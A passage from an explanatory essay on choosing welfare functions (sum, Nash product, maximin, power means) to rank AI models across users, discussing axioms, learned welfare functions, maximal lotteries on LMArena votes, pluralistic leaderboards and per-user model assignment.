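| Utilitarian | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nash | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Maximin | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The utilitarian choice gives the two inflexible people nothing. The maximin choice gives everyone the same score, so the flexible people get no benefit from being easy to please. Moulin considers the utilitarian choice too harsh on the inflexible pair and the maximin choice too soft on them, and prefers the Nash result. In a simpler version where each person likes only one station, Nash gives each station airtime in proportion to its number of fans, whereas the utilitarian choice is to play the most popular station all day.

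Nash also removes one incentive to misreport preferences. Under the sum, a listener can gain by claiming to enjoy the music they like more than they do, and under maximin by claiming to enjoy it less. Neither claim affects the Nash ranking, which doesn't depend on the unit each person's utility is measured in. Users who know how an evaluator will combine their ratings could misreport them in the same ways. But Moulin notes that people can still influence both Nash and maximin by raising the zero point of their utility scale, which makes every option look worse for them.

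Kaneko and Nakamura's origin is an obvious target for critics, because requiring it to be one of the worst states does not determine how bad it is. Suppose an evaluator uses the Nash score to place a facility on a street that runs from 0 to 1, with one resident at 0 and another at 0.5. If the only possible states are locations on the street, the worst for both residents is a facility at 1. With that origin, the residents' scores for a facility at *y*, up to 0.5, are 1 − *y* and *y*, and their product is highest at *y* = 0.5. If the origin is instead a state in which both residents must travel the length of the street, the scores are 1 − *y* and 0.5 + *y*, and their product is highest at *y* = 0.25.

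Each origin is the worst state for both residents among the states considered, yet the facility goes on one resident's doorstep under the first origin and halfway between the two residents under the second. Choosing between such origins requires a judgement about people's lives that the axioms do not supply.

### A fact about benefits or a moral priority?

People who rank by the product can mean two different things. One is that each extra point benefits a user less than the one before. If the tenth hour a tool saves someone is worth less to them than the first, the logarithm of hours saved may measure their benefit better than the number of hours. Adding up the logarithms is then ordinary utilitarianism with a better measure of welfare. The claim that benefits diminish is factual, and evidence about users' choices and experiences could refute it.

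The other meaning is moral. The philosopher Derek Parfit's priority view holds that benefits matter more when the people who receive them are worse off. Greaves gives its usual formula, in which the evaluator applies a concave function to each person's well-being and then adds the results. The same one-unit gain in welfare therefore matters more for a user whose welfare is 1 than for a user whose welfare is 10. Because this is a moral claim, evidence about how much users enjoy their tenth hour can't refute it.

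The two meanings lead to different decisions once an evaluator measures welfare well. Suppose researchers replace hours saved with a scale on which every point is worth the same to whoever receives it. An evaluator who multiplied hours only because each extra hour brings less benefit should add the new scores, while one who holds the priority view should keep using a concave function.

An evaluator can also hold both views. If the benefit of a score is its square root and the evaluator gives priority by taking the square root of each benefit, the result is the fourth root of the score, or *p* = 0.25. With diminishing benefits alone, *p* is 0.5. Model A beats B at 0.5 but loses at 0.25, so adding the moral view changes the winner. If an evaluator simply chooses an exponent for raw scores, readers can't tell how much of that choice rests on evidence.

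The priority view has an awkward consequence when only one user is involved. Suppose one model would give that user a welfare of 3.5, another would give 1 or 9 with equal probability, and the user prefers the second, which has the higher expected welfare of 5. An evaluator who gives priority by adding logarithms would choose the first, because the geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, which is less than 3.5. The evaluator would overrule the user even though nobody else's interests are at stake. Defenders can answer that the user will be badly off if the gamble fails, and that a benefit in that case matters more. An evaluator who finds this unconvincing should make the function only as concave as the facts about diminishing benefits support.

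### Should unaffected users matter?

On the priority view, how much a benefit matters depends on how well off its recipient is, not on how well off others are. This leads to separability, which Moulin calls independence of unconcerned agents. If a user scores the same under two models, changing that shared score should not alter which model ranks higher.

Suppose one model scores 4 and 8 with two users, another scores 5 with both, and a third user gives both models the same score. The table shows which model ranks higher under each function when the third user's score is 9 and when it is 2.

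| Function | Third user at 9 | Third user at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 |
| Product | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 |
| Minimum | 5 and 5 | tie |
| Leximin | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Mean of the two worst-off | 4 and 8 | 5 and 5 |

The sum always passes the test of ignoring a user who is unaffected by the choice of model, because that user adds the same amount to both totals. The product passes if that user's score is positive, but a score of zero makes the models tie. Maximin fails because the models tie when the unaffected user has the lowest score, though adding that user never reverses a strict preference. Leximin passes because it breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores.

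The mean of the two worst-off users fails more seriously, because the unaffected user's score changes which model wins. The mean of the worst tenth has the same problem. It is a good replacement for the minimum when scores are noisy, but an evaluator who adopts it lets the scores of users unaffected by the choice between models determine the winner.

Separability lets an evaluator comparing two models ignore everyone the models serve equally well. Moulin makes the related point that, without separability, the evaluator must define exactly whose welfare counts before making any comparison. With a chatbot, that could mean deciding whether to count people who tried it once or who live where it is unavailable.

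But someone who cares about inequality itself has a reason to reject separability. They care whether a user at 5 is level with others or far behind them, which depends partly on whether an unaffected user is at 9 or at 2. On the priority view, such comparisons don't matter in themselves. Evaluators who choose the sum or the product accept separability, which is a moral commitment as well as a convenience.

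### The axioms behind the power means

Separability does much of the work in singling out the power means. Moulin starts from an ordering that can compare any two lists of scores consistently, improves when anyone gains and treats people alike. He then adds four conditions:

1. Small changes in scores never cause a jump in the ranking (continuity).
2. Unaffected users do not matter (separability). With continuity, this means that the evaluator adds up $g(u_i)$ for some increasing function *g*.
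3. Multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number does not change the ranking (independence of common scale).
4. A Pigou-Dalton transfer never makes the outcome worse.

The third condition restricts the shape of *g*. The exchange rate between users at *a* and *b* is the ratio of the slopes of *g* at those two scores. If doubling all scores cannot change the ranking, the rate between users at 1 and 10 must equal the rate between users at 2 and 20. In general, the rate can depend only on the ratio of the two scores, which requires the slope of *g* to be proportional to a power of the score. The remaining options are $u^p$ with a positive *p*, $\ln u$, and $-u^{p}$ with a negative *p*, which are the functions that generate the power means. The fourth condition limits *p* to 1 or less.

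The sum and the product satisfy every condition on the list. Maximin breaks separability and can ignore gains, while leximin keeps separability but breaks continuity. Both appear only at the limit of the family, as *p* goes to negative infinity, so an evaluator who accepts all the conditions can come as close to them as desired but can't adopt either.

These conditions fix the ranking but not the size of the welfare score, since squaring every welfare score would leave the order unchanged. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* adds two conditions. Doubling every user's score must double the welfare score, and if every user scores 1, the welfare score must be 1. With these added, the welfare score is the power mean itself, in the same units as the users' scores. The paper concludes that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of welfare functions.

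That conclusion depends on independence of common scale, which requires a meaningful zero. For ratings with an arbitrary zero, an evaluator might prefer a ranking that doesn't change when everyone's scores rise by the same constant. If this condition replaces the third, the evaluator can either add up the scores themselves or use a different family of functions, adding up $-e^{-au}$ for some positive number *a*. In that family, the exchange rate depends on the difference between two scores instead of their ratio.

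If *a* is about 0.256, a gain for a user at 1 counts ten times as much as a gain for a user at 10, as it does under Nash, and the models rank in the Nash order of B, A, C. Recoding the ratings to run from 0 to 9 would change the Nash order but not this one. Unlike under Nash, though, the unit matters. If every score doubles and *a* stays the same, a gain for the first user counts 100 times as much as a gain for the second, up from ten times.

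### Is a welfare score only a diagnostic?

An evaluator might reply that a welfare score is only a diagnostic. Computing the minimum shows how a model treats its worst-off user, which can be useful even to someone who doesn't accept maximin. Manski cites a precedent from the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that economists may legitimately work out the consequences of value judgements they do not share.

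The reply is sound when the evaluator states whose judgement the function expresses, or reports several functions without choosing between them. It is weaker for a single ranking that other people use to choose a model. For example, anyone who picks the RM method over IPL based on the averages in Kim and Choi's robot experiments applies the one-for-one exchange rate, whether or not the researchers endorsed it. Manski warns that his fellow economists sometimes present a welfare function as merely practical when they chose it to support a policy they already favoured.

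A plain average is already a utilitarian score, so reporting one also endorses a welfare function. Rosenfeld and Xu suggest treating correct predictions as a scarce resource. A model of limited capacity can't be right for everybody, so an evaluator who chooses the model with the highest average accuracy is also deciding which users will get correct answers.

The average has a good claim to be a neutral description because it is the score to expect from a randomly chosen user. The minimum similarly describes the worst result in the test. The geometric mean has no equally simple description, so evaluators who report it will find it harder to say that they are only describing the data. But the average and the minimum alone do not show which model is best for a whole population. An evaluator needs something like Harsanyi's argument to conclude that A is the better model because a random user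 can expect a higher score with it, and something like Rawls's to conclude that A is the worst model because its minimum score is the lowest.

An institution can adopt an average openly, as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence does. Manski describes how it uses average valuations of quality-adjusted life years to advise the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. The scale sets death at 0 and a year in perfect health at 1, and researchers design it so that a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as one from 0.6 to 0.8. People who think the sicker patient's gain should count for more can see which assumption to dispute. An evaluator who ranks AI models by their mean rating likewise assumes that a rise from 2 to 4 is worth as much as one from 6 to 8, and can say so openly.

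## What can an evaluator do when the three functions disagree?

When the three rankings conflict, an evaluator can report which values favour each model, ask people which values they hold, recommend several models instead of one, or give different users different models.

### Reporting where each model leads

The most cautious response is to drop the models that nobody should choose and then show which values favour each of the rest. Suppose the evaluator is comparing A, B, C, the old model that scored 4, 4, 4 and 2, and a new model J that scores 7, 5, 5 and 4. B, C and J have generalised Lorenz dominance over the old model, so the evaluator can drop it without choosing a welfare function. None of the other four models dominates another.

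| Model | Values of *p* at which it leads | Weight of a gain at 1 relative to a gain at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 0.29 | 1 to about 5 |
| B | 0.29 to −2.01 | about 5 to about 1,000 |
| C | below −2.01 | above about 1,000 |
| J | none | none |

The last column lets readers use the table without knowing what a power mean is. A reader who thinks a small gain for a user at 1 should count 50 times as much as the same gain for a user at 10 would choose model B.

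The width of the range over which a model leads is no evidence of its merit. C's range of *p* is infinite only because the exponent has no lower limit, while A's range is 0.71 wide. A model can also lead over two separate ranges, as X does against Y, so the evaluator has to list both.

J leads at no value of *p*, but some defensible functions outside this family rank it first. Suppose a point below 4 counts five times as much as a point between 4 and 7, and points above 7 add nothing. Measured from 4, J totals 5, B and C total 4 each, and A totals −6. An evaluator should therefore keep J in the table and report that it leads at no value of *p*, instead of dropping it along with the old model.

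An evaluator who publishes a table of ranges should also state what a score of 0 means, because the ranges depend on it. If the evaluator recodes the ratings to run from 0 to 9, B's range becomes 0.59 to −1.36.

### Learning the function from people's judgements

Most people can say which of two outcomes they prefer, even though few could name their exponent. If someone judges by a power mean and prefers B to A, their *p* must be below 0.29. If they also prefer B to C, it is above −2.01, and if they prefer Y to X, it is between −0.53 and 0.53. Together, these three preferences place *p* between −0.53 and 0.29, a range that includes Nash but excludes utilitarian and maximin scoring.

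*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) works out how many such answers a learner needs. The learner receives pairs of options, each with a list of everyone's utilities, along with the option a decision-maker preferred in each pair. It then looks for the power mean that best fits those choices. If everyone counts equally, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. This is because the ranking of two lists can reverse only a limited number of times as the exponent *p* varies, so a set of comparisons can divide the possible values of *p* into only a limited number of ranges.

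If the decision-maker may give some people more weight than others and the learner has to work out those weights too, learning takes roughly a thousand times as many comparisons when there are a thousand people. If each answer is wrong with probability *ρ*, the number of comparisons also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*ρ*)², which is about 1.6 when 10% of answers are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

These guarantees assume the learner has every user's exact utility and that all utilities are positive. They concern how well the learner predicts the decision-maker's choices, not how close its estimate of *p* is to the true value. If the decision-maker doesn't use a power mean, the learner still returns the best-fitting one, which may describe their values badly.

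Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on utilities estimated for 18 people involved with a US food-donation charity, such as donors, volunteers and recipients. They simulated the judgements by fixing *p* and the weights and generating comparisons from them. The learned value of *p* was less stable when the true value was −1.62 than when it was 1.62. They suggest this is because changing a negative *p* has less effect on how well the function fits the choices. This is a problem for an evaluator choosing between B and C, because the boundary between them lies at *p* = −2.01.

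An evaluator who learns a function must also decide whose judgement to learn from. User 4 would choose C out of self-interest, so respondents should compare anonymous lists of scores without knowing which score is theirs. Even then they may disagree. If 60 people's answers fit A and 40 people's fit C, the evaluator still has to choose how to combine those answers, as with the original scores.

Two of the four researchers, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira, later worked on a method that starts from votes and returns a mix of models, without looking for a shared welfare function.

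### Choosing a mix of models

This work builds on an older method, the maximal lottery, which treats choosing a model as a game. One player picks a model or assigns each model a probability of being picked, and an opponent picks a rival. The first player's payoff is the share of votes their model wins against the rival. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that wins at least half the votes on average against every rival. If one model beats all others head to head, the lottery always picks it.

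*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice can depend heavily on who votes. In its example, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each by 80 per cent to 20. Spanish-speaking voters differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80 to 20. If English speakers have 51 per cent of the weight, the lottery always picks model 1. If they have 49 per cent, it picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each.

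A robust lottery instead maximises the lowest win rate across all groups and all rivals. In the illustration, it picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third. Its win rate never falls below 40 per cent, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20 per cent of Spanish speakers' votes against model 3. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3 among Spanish speakers, even though both groups prefer model 1 to model 2. No lottery can guarantee more than 50 per cent, because the opponent can always use the same lottery.

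Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers. They grouped 37,109 votes on 23 models, cast from April to July 2025, by the language of the prompt. The standard lottery picked Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The robust lottery mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, making the lottery more robust raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

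The exact mix is less certain than the general result. English accounts for 26,172 of the votes and Chinese for only 2,565, spread over 253 possible pairs of models. One of the sharpest disagreements between languages is over Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, where the preference for the Gemini model on Chinese prompts is based on five votes. Like any minimum, the worst group's win rate can be unreliable when groups are small.

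A robust lottery resembles maximin but can recommend something quite different. If each of the four users represents a group that always votes for the higher-scoring model, the robust lottery picks A and C half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of 25 per cent with every user. It never picks B, because B never beats anyone's favourite. User 4 gets an average score of 3 from this lottery, compared with 5 from C, the maximin winner.

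The lottery would also stay the same if all three models served user 4 well, because it uses only win rates.

### Ranking for people who try several models

A leaderboard can also help users with minority tastes by placing something they like near the top. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) adapts a condition from committee elections called local stability. A top *k* is locally stable if, for every model left out of it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to all *k* models in it. A ranking is locally stable if its top *k* is locally stable for every *k*.

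The paper's example has six models, a to f. Sixty per cent of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40 per cent in reverse. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top, but 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, which is more than the third that local stability allows. Moving f into the top three solves the problem. The paper also constructs a second population with exactly the same head-to-head results, where everyone's favourite is a, b or c. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard is the same for both populations, so a fairer leaderboard needs several votes from the same user.

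Haghtalab and colleagues then simulated users from LMArena data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated each user's ranking by randomly varying the Bradley-Terry ranking for one category. When users in a category mostly agreed, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability at the top four and the top five. With more variation among users, it violated local stability only at the top five, and with the most variation, it never did. Their own two methods were stable at every cut-off.

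The simulation is better evidence for these methods than the theory is. The proof for a shortlist guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied users stays within about 16 times the permitted share, and turning shortlists into a full ranking multiplies that limit by at least four. With 20 models, the resulting limit is above 100 per cent at every cut-off, so the proof guarantees nothing about a full ranking of that size. The methods also have to choose which pairs each user sees, so an evaluator cannot apply them directly to votes LMArena has already collected.

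Local stability is weaker than maximin when the list is short. For a single winner, the permitted share is 100 per cent, so the condition can't choose between A, B and C. A quarter of users, like user 4, can insist on a model they like only once the list has five places. But maximin would accept a leaderboard with C on top and near-copies of C below it, while local stability would reject it if enough users preferred something else. Local stability also assumes that people try all the models near the top and keep the one they like best.

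### Giving different users different models

If each user keeps the model they like best, the evaluator may not need a single winner. Giving A to users 1 to 3 and C to user 4 produces scores of 10, 10, 10 and 5. This assignment has a higher sum and product than any single model, and its lowest score equals the best minimum any single model achieves.

| Models on offer | User scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
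|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each measure | | 31 | 1512 | 5 |
| A and B | 10, 10, 10, 3 | 33 | 3000 | 3 |
| B and C | 9, 8, 7, 5 | 29 | 2520 | 5 |
| A and C | 10, 10, 10, 5 | **35** | **5000** | **5** |

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If each user gets the model that scores highest for them, no user would do better with another model, so the assignment is at least as good under all three functions as giving everyone the same model. The argument doesn't require comparing one user's scores with another's.

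The three functions disagree again when the choice of models is limited. If A and C cannot be offered together, offering A and B gives the highest sum and product, but offering B and C gives the highest minimum. A higher price can have a similar effect. Suppose offering both A and C raises the price, which lowers every user's score by 1.5 points. The scores are then 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 3.5, with a sum of 29, a product of about 2149 and a minimum of 3.5. Among this assignment and the three single models, the assignment now has the highest product, but A has the highest sum and C has the highest minimum.

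The evaluator also has to know which model each user prefers. Suppose a system guesses each user's better model correctly with probability *r* and otherwise gives them the other one. The expected sum is 16 + 19*r*, which is higher than the sum from giving everyone A only if *r* is above 79 per cent. User 4's expected score is 1 + 4*r*, so any chance of error leaves user 4 worse off on average than if everyone got C. Letting users try the models themselves avoids wrong guesses but takes their time, which Park and colleagues also count in their model of an AI tool's questions.

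### How different are individual rankings?

Assigning models to users is worthwhile only if the users' preferences differ. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, studied this with an older set of Chatbot Arena votes covering 20 models. Of its 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had voted at least 25 times. They ranked the models for each user and compared each ranking with the one based on everyone's votes, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

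With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation between individual users' rankings and the aggregate ranking was only 0.04, and 57 per cent of users were below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail most users. But when they used Elo ratings on the same votes, the average correlation was 0.43. If users' votes were unrelated to the aggregate ranking, Elo should also have given a correlation near zero.

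Sparse data can explain much of the gap between the two figures. These users averaged 59 queries each, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's comparisons, and in only two or three for a user with 25 votes. The Bradley-Terry method gives an extreme score to a model that wins or loses all of its few comparisons, so one or two votes can send it to the top or bottom of a user's ranking. Elo starts every model at the same rating and changes that rating by at most 32 points per vote, so rarely seen models stay near the middle.

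The researchers suggest instead that Elo hides real differences by smoothing each user's ratings towards the aggregate. That seems unlikely, because each user's Elo ratings come only from that user's votes. Smoothing can pull them towards the common starting value but not towards other users' rankings.

Even 0.43 may overstate how much users differ. If all users agreed perfectly and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a user's observed win rates from six comparisons per model would have a chance error of about 20 points and a correlation of about 0.6 with the true rates. With two or three comparisons per model, the correlation would be about 0.43. The 15-point spread is an assumption, but the calculation shows that sampling error alone could produce a figure like the one for Elo.

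Careless votes add further noise. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Defines "Best"?* that over a thousand LMArena prompts were just greetings such as "hi there". Users picked a winner in 79 per cent of these cases, although the answers often barely differed. A better test of personal taste would split each user's votes in half and check whether the halves agree with each other more than with other people's votes.

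Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. This cut the error by 35 per cent for Elo and 12 per cent for Bradley-Terry, compared with predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they measured the error on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose the design of their prediction models, so the gains are probably smaller for new users.

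Users could instead weight the ranking by what they need. About 30 per cent of the LMArena prompts that Jung and colleagues analysed concern programming, so the default ranking may serve a novelist poorly. They built an interface in which people choose the kinds of prompts that matter to them, set a weight for each, and see the ranking change. They tried it with only ten people, in a study of how people explore rankings, and didn't test whether those people ended up with better models.

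### When a model's answers affect other people

An assignment that suits every user can still harm people who didn't choose the model. Suppose users 1 to 3 use A to write messages to user 4, and each of them lowers user 4's score by one point. User 4's score then drops from 5 to 2, even though user 4 still uses C. Compared with everyone using C, the assignment still has a higher sum (32 versus 20) and product (2000 versus 625), but its minimum is now lower (2 versus 5).

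In other cases, people have to share one output. The groups in Bakker and colleagues' experiment needed a single statement that everyone could agree on, and an office with one set of speakers can play only one piece of music at a time. A court or benefits office that gave each claimant a different model might treat similar cases differently. In these cases, the evaluator has to choose one model for everyone, and the outcome table should include everyone the model affects, even people who don't use it.
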